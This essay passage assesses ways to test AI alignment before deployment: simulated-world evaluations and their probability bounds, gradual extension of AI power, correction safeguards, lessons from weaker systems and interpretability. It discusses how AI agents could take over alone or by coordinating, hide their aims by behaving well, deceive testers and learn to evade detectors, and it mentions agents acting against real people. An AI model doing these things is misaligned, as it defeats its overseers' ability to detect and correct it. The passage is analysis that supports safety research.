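Adam Kalai, who works on safety at OpenAI, also wants to test the procedure (*Evaluating Alignment Processes Rather than Models*, 2025). In a short talk, he proposed that developers write the code that trains and aligns a model, then run all of it in many simulated worlds, each with its own invented training data and simulated people. In each world, a program would check whether the resulting model had caused a failure, such as taking control or helping someone kill everyone. Developers could run each simulation for as long as they liked, which they can't do in the real world.

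This would turn a principle such as "don't kill everyone" into something a program can check, and give the developers a sample from which to calculate a probability. Kalai did not go through his theorem in the talk, but the rule of three gives a simple version. If the developers draw 300 worlds independently from a distribution and the procedure succeeds in all of them, the upper bound on its chance of failing in the next one is about 1%.

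To apply the bound to reality, the developers have to assume that the real world is another draw from the same distribution. This assumption is the weakest part of the proposal, and Kalai acknowledges the difficulty. The real world came first, and the developers have to invent a distribution that could plausibly have produced it.

The distribution can include worlds like the real one but make them far too rare. Suppose the procedure fails in every world with a certain feature and in no others. One simulated world in 1,000 has this feature, and so does the real world. The chance that 300 simulated worlds show no failure is 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 74%, but the procedure is certain to fail in the real one. If no kind of world is more than k times as likely in reality as in the simulations, the developers have to multiply their upper limit on the probability of failure by k, much as with the simulated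 refunds. Here k is at least 1,000, so the limit rises from 1% to at least 10, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't exceed 1.

Yudkowsky goes further and says that a difference between test conditions and real ones invalidates all mathematical guarantees. A weaker guarantee survives if someone can bound k, but nobody has a method for doing that with whole worlds, so his objection is strong in practice.

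The worlds may not be independent either. If the same language model generates the people and documents in all 300, they will share its omissions. Developers could also be misled by trying many procedures. A procedure that fails in 1% of worlds has about a 5% chance of passing all 300. If developers try 50 such procedures, there is about a 92% chance that at least one will pass. They can avoid being misled by retesting the chosen procedure in new worlds. The same precaution would help Cannell, who also wants to compare many designs.

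Developers must also decide how powerful the simulated AI should be. Tests on weak models leave out the system that people are worried about, but testing full-strength models means training a potentially dangerous AI 300 times, and Korzekwa warns that it may do harm before release. Kalai's talk offers no solution to this problem, while Cannell proposes keeping the agents ignorant.

Kalai claims only that many varied worlds are better than one. If developers rely on a single simulation and get it wrong, they have no guarantee, whereas a broad range of simulations may still expose a problem. That seems right, and it is a good reason to use the method to look for failures, even if the probability it produces means little.

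### Granting power gradually

Carlsmith suggests keeping the world strong enough that no single AI could take it over. There would then be no critical try with a single agent, but several agents might still take over between them. He distinguishes four cases.

| Who could take over | What would have to happen | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | It tries | Everyone else stays powerful enough to stop it |
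| A group that coordinates | All of them try together | People rely less on AI to restrain AI, and cut off the agents' means of coordinating |
| Many separate agents, within a short time | They make similar choices at about the same time | Very little, since the agents don't need to communicate |
| Many separate agents, over a long time | They make similar choices further apart | People notice and correct each case before the next |

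Testing agents one at a time reveals little about how they behave together. The attack on Hugging Face showed that coordination between agents is plausible.

Developers could also extend an AI's powers in small steps and stop at the first sign of trouble, much as the shop raises its refund limit. To rely on this, they would have to show that a dangerous system would misbehave at an early step rather than wait like a patient fraudster. Yudkowsky says that lending someone ten dollars can't show whether they are fit to look after a billion.

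They would also have to show that they could correct a problem faster than it grows. Yudkowsky's example is the German invasion of France in 1940. The troops crossed the border one battalion after another, but France had no time to rebuild its defences in between. In AISI's cyber tests, three days passed before anyone noticed that agents were acting against real people. Three days was soon enough with those agents, but might not be with much more capable ones.

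Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) argues that even if nobody can solve alignment, developers may be able to catch and fix a misaligned model. It would make safeguards for correcting course a top priority, and it compares them to the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. The safeguards would have to keep working when the system goes wrong. Viking 1 had such a safeguard, a radio link through which engineers could repair its software. In 1982 they sent an update that accidentally overwrote the program for pointing the antenna, and they never regained contact.

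### Learning from weaker systems

Some alignment researchers are more hopeful about experiments. Comments on *Irretrievability* quote Paul Christiano, who expects people to learn a lot from trial and error, and Sam Marks, who points out that AI systems may try to deceive people before they are good at it. Early, clumsy attempts would give developers a chance to study the problem.

According to Yudkowsky, this would require researchers to predict every dangerous problem that will appear later, produce all of those problems in weaker systems, and find solutions that still work in the stronger ones. The incidents of 2026 show that some serious problems appear early enough to study, but they can't show that no others will appear later or that the repairs will last.

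How much weaker systems help depends on how many dangerous designs they expose. Suppose half of all designs are dangerous, and tests on weaker versions expose a share d of those while passing every safe one. The chance that a design that passes is dangerous is then

(1 − d) / (2 − d)

The chance is still 50% if d is 0, but falls to 33% if d is 0.5, 9% if d is 0.9 and 1% if d is 0.99. Yudkowsky's argument implies that d is low for systems clever enough to hide their aims, while Christiano's and Marks's remarks suggest that it could be much higher. Nobody has measured d for such systems. One commenter similarly says that the dispute is over how much learning transfers, and that *Irretrievability* doesn't settle how much does.

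Another commenter thinks that whether there is a critical try depends on how alignment fails. A system that secretly plans to seize power would create one, while a system that cheats on its tasks or makes strange mistakes might do a lot of damage but still leave people a chance to fix it.

A third objection is that an AI attempting a takeover may also get only one try, in which case the first attempt might well fail and serve as a warning. One respondent answers that in a war both sides get one try and one of them still wins, and doubts that a failed takeover would lead people to prevent later ones permanently.

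### Evidence other than behaviour

If a system can hide its aims by behaving well, developers might look inside it instead. One commenter on *Irretrievability* places much of their remaining hope in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a network, because it could catch a plan before the system acts on it, which would turn a critical failure into an ordinary one.

For this to work, researchers would have to show that their tools find dangerous plans in networks known to contain them, including networks that have learned to hide them. They would also have to show that the tools still work on more capable models, and avoid using the tools in training. Yudkowsky warns that if developers train a model until a detector stops finding bad thoughts, they may end up with bad thoughts that are harder to detect. He adds that finding a dangerous plan in one model doesn't tell anyone how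 to build a model without one.

Theory could make sandbox results more convincing. If developers knew why a procedure should produce aligned models, and the theory correctly predicted what happened in many different simulated worlds, they would have some reason to expect its predictions to hold in the real world. They would have much less reason if they had found the procedure by trial and error. The theory would have to make predictions that could have turned out wrong, and explain why the differences between the simulations and reality don't matter.

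Yudkowsky says that mathematics can't prove an AI safe even in principle, because a proof covers only what its assumptions describe. A formal proof might still establish something narrower, such as that a program can't send a payment without a valid approval. That proof would hold whatever the AI wanted, as long as the hardware worked as described and the AI couldn't trick someone into approving the payment.

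He notes that engineers at Chernobyl had a written theory of why their reactor would not explode. According to a commenter, at least two people had worked out beforehand how it could explode, and the operating manual forbade the conditions that would allow it. But the control room did not display the value operators needed to know when they were close to those conditions. The value had to come from a computer in another building.
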